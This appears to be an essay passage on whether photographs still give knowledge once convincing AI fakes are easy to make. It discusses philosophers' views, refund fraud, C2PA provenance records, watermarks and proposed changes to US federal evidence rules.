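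The rate of fakes also depends on what the picture shows. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) considers whether fakes do their damage by existing or whether it is enough that people could make them. Suppose a real video shows a politician using a slur, and opponents were about to fake the same scene but dropped the plan when the real video appeared. No fake exists, yet viewers could easily have been fooled. But if the ability to make fakes were enough, hardly any photograph could give knowledge, since people have long been able to doctor photographs. A video of a politician uttering a platitude would also be as suspect as one of the slur.

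Harris concludes that the danger comes from how likely fakes are in a given environment. This fits the calculation better than counting snakes does, because the ratio already includes the probability of a fake if the event had not happened. Nobody gains much by faking a platitude, so the rate of fakes there stays near the top of the table, while the rate for refund claims may be much further down.

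Fakes can threaten knowledge even when the picture in front of the viewer is real. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, describes Taylor Matthews's example of a radiologist who correctly judges that a scan shows no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has added generated tumours to the other scans in the batch. He could easily have opened one of those and been wrong, so his belief seems too lucky to count as knowledge. If the hacker had altered only one scan in the batch, most people would say that the radiologist knows. Drawing the line between the two cases is hard, and the same difficulty arises for a seller who opens one honest customer's photograph among many fakes.

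### Why the system might survive

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that fakes reduce the information photographs carry, but doubt that the loss is serious. They point out that animal signals remain useful despite a good deal of cheating, and describe four things that keep them reliable. The sender and receiver may have a common interest, as a chick and its parent do. A signal may be physically hard to fake, like the vibrations that reveal a spider's weight when it shakes a web. Cheating may leave an animal worse off than signalling honestly would. Other animals may also punish cheats.

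They find all four in photography. People who share family albums or advertise holiday flats usually want accurate pictures. Cameras work automatically, which limits what a photographer can change. Newspapers punish photographers who doctor their work. In their 2022 paper, they wrote that making a convincing fake required a powerful graphics processor, editing skill and time.

The last point no longer holds up well. All 1,200 fakes in the experiment were made from typed descriptions, without retouching. The customer with the intact vase can now fake a picture of a broken one more easily than she can take an honest one, which would require breaking a vase. She and the seller also don't share an interest in accuracy, and he can punish her only if he finds out. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that photography could lose its reliability if honest and dishonest pictures became equally easy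 to make. That seems to have happened for refund claims, while family albums still have most of their protection against fakes.

Even when fakes are common, it can be worthwhile to keep believing pictures if believing a fake does little harm and doubting a real one does a lot. Suppose a seller receives 100 refund claims with pictures, 60 of them fraudulent. Each refund costs £20, and refusing an honest customer loses £60 of future business. Paying every claim wastes 60 × £20 = £1,200, while refusing every claim loses 40 × £60 = £2,400, so the seller should pay.

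This is a good reason to be generous with refunds, but it doesn't make the photograph good evidence. If fakes were so common that a picture made damage no more probable, the seller would make the same decisions without pictures and could stop asking for them. In a murder trial, believing a fake is the more serious mistake, because it could put an innocent person in prison.

Finally, Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that fakes depend on the trust they exploit. If people stopped believing photographs, nobody would gain by faking them, so trust and faking should settle into some balance. This makes a total collapse of trust less likely. But the balance could settle at a ratio of 5 as easily as at 80, and the difference would matter a great deal to a juror.

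### Perception, testimony and showing

Other philosophers worry less about how much information a photograph provides than about what kind of evidence it is. Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings support our trust in what people say, because they can expose lies and because people are less likely to lie when they might be recorded. Convincing fakes weaken both effects, because a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake.

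Rini also suggests that photographs may already have been reduced from perceptual evidence to testimony. We normally believe what a photograph shows unless we have reason to doubt it, whereas a painting gives us knowledge only if the painter was skilled and honest. Once any photograph might be a forgery, we have to rely on the honesty of whoever presents it, as we do with a painter.

Magnus replies that this confuses our habit of trusting a type of picture with the way the picture depends on its subject. If official blueprints were almost always accurate, we would be right to trust them by default, but a blueprint would still be testimony because it depends on what the person who drew it believed. Likewise, a photograph still depends mechanically on its subject even if nobody trusts it by default. A viewer may have to take someone's word that it is a photograph, or investigate where the file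 came from, but she doesn't need anyone's word for what it shows.

Suppose a witness gives a detective what she says is her photograph of a dented van, and he spots the number plate of a car in the background that she never noticed. If the picture is a photograph, he has learned something she couldn't have told him, but if it came from a generator, the number plate is probably invented. Magnus is right that the arrival of fakes hasn't changed what a real photograph is, but Rini is right that the detective now needs a reason to think he has one before he can rely on the number plate.

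Hyska's *The politics of past and future* looks at the same change from the perspective of the person offering the picture. It uses the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling. If I tell you that aloe soothes sunburn, I expect you to believe it because you see that I want you to. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, she can conclude that John is dead without trusting Herod. Hyska holds that a photograph could work like the head as long as people thought that an individual couldn't easily fabricate one.

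Once anybody can generate a convincing picture, she argues, an honest photographer loses this power. Viewers who distrust the photographer won't accept that the picture is a photograph, and those who trust her will accept this on her word, so she is again telling them what happened rather than showing them.

Hyska thinks this is a loss even when the audience believes the truth. Suppose I have seen a video of a local politician's crimes and ask you to campaign against him, at some risk to your business. If I can only tell you about the video, you rely on me for your reasons to act, but I don't rely on you for mine. Showing you the video makes us more equal and respects your ability to judge for yourself.

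Joshua Habgood-Coote argues against this kind of pessimism that people have faked photographs since the early days of photography, and that professional norms, not the camera alone, kept photographs trustworthy. If so, new norms could do the same again. Hyska accepts that they might, but replies that trustworthiness also depends on technology. In 2005, for example, video would have been much harder to fake than photographs even without any norms.

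Her account of the trusting audience may need a qualification. If you trust me that a picture is a photograph, you can still find things in it that I missed, as the detective did with the number plate, whereas you can't if I only tell you what I saw. With the photograph, you depend on me only for where it came from and can judge the rest yourself, so some of the equality remains.

In *Deepfakes and depiction*, Pierini also describes how easily viewers can judge a photorealistic picture by the wrong standard. A photograph is correct if it matches what was in front of the lens, while a deepfake, on his view, is correct if it matches what its maker intended. Viewers can no longer tell which standard applies just by looking. Some pictures need both. In a real photograph of a receipt with a generated total, the paper should match what was photographed, and the total should match what the person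 who changed it intended.

### What a signed record certifies

All of these difficulties would shrink if viewers could find out how a file was first made. One proposal is to attach a signed provenance record, which the C2PA standard calls Content Credentials. The camera or program computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if the file were changed. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and a description of how it made the picture. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and that the file still has the same hash. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, such as "cropped" or "edited with generative AI".

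A valid record can therefore show which device or program signed the file, what edits the signers reported, and that nobody has altered the file since the last signature. The detective with the number plate needed this information. It doesn't show that the scene was what it appears to be. Someone can smash a different vase, move the damaged parcel to another doorstep, or stage a moon landing in a Hollywood studio, as Abell imagined, and photograph it with a signing camera. Someone can also photograph a screen, as the tester of Samsung's phone did with a blurred Moon. In each case the record would correctly show that a camera took the picture, but the viewer could still be wrong about what it shows.

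The signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user got the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

A missing record will count more against a picture as more devices add records. If 10 per cent of genuine photographs and no fakes have a record, a genuine photograph is 0.9 times as likely as a fake to lack one, so a missing record barely lowers the chance that a picture is genuine. If 95 per cent of genuine photographs have one, the ratio falls to 0.05, and a missing record becomes strong evidence against the picture. Honest people with old phones, or whose messaging service strips the record from the file, would then find it harder to be believed.

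A watermark such as Google's SynthID marks AI-generated pictures rather than genuine photographs. Tan and colleagues note that some commercial generators don't add a watermark, and that people can run open models on their own computers without one. Someone can also remove a watermark by passing the picture through a second model that repaints it slightly, with no visible change. A watermark is therefore good evidence that AI made or edited a picture, but its absence is weak evidence that a camera took it.

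### Proposed rules for American courts

American federal courts have never required this much proof of origin. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the person who offers a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what she claims. Usually a witness testifies that it fairly shows the scene. Courts therefore already rely partly on somebody's word when they admit a photograph, as Rini fears we will all have to do, though the jury may still find things in it that the witness didn't mention.

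The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has worked on two proposals. The first, Rule 707, covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If a human expert's testimony to the same conclusion would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, the machine's output would too. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule exempts simple scientific instruments. It could apply to a video openly enhanced with AI, or to the score from a program that detects fakes. It would do little about the generated vase, because the person who sends it says it is a photograph.

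The second proposal, a draft addition to Rule 901, deals with suspected fakes. The objecting party would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one.

The judiciary published Rule 707 in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The committee kept the draft on fakes in reserve without publishing it, partly because courts had seen few disputed cases. Neither is in force as of December 2026. Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027, even if the judiciary's committees, the Supreme Court and Congress all let it through at the first opportunity.

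The draft's first step would stop a party from forcing an inquiry just by calling a genuine photograph fake, as Trump did with the pictures of the crowds. Courts might want that protection because ordinary viewers in the experiment rejected about half of the real receipts. But the experiment also suggests that the step could be hard to pass when the suspicion is right. A homeowner who receives a generated picture of damage to her neighbour's car may have only her own word that the damage never happened, and a detection program will probably classify the picture as real. She would do better to ask for the original file and a chance to inspect the car.
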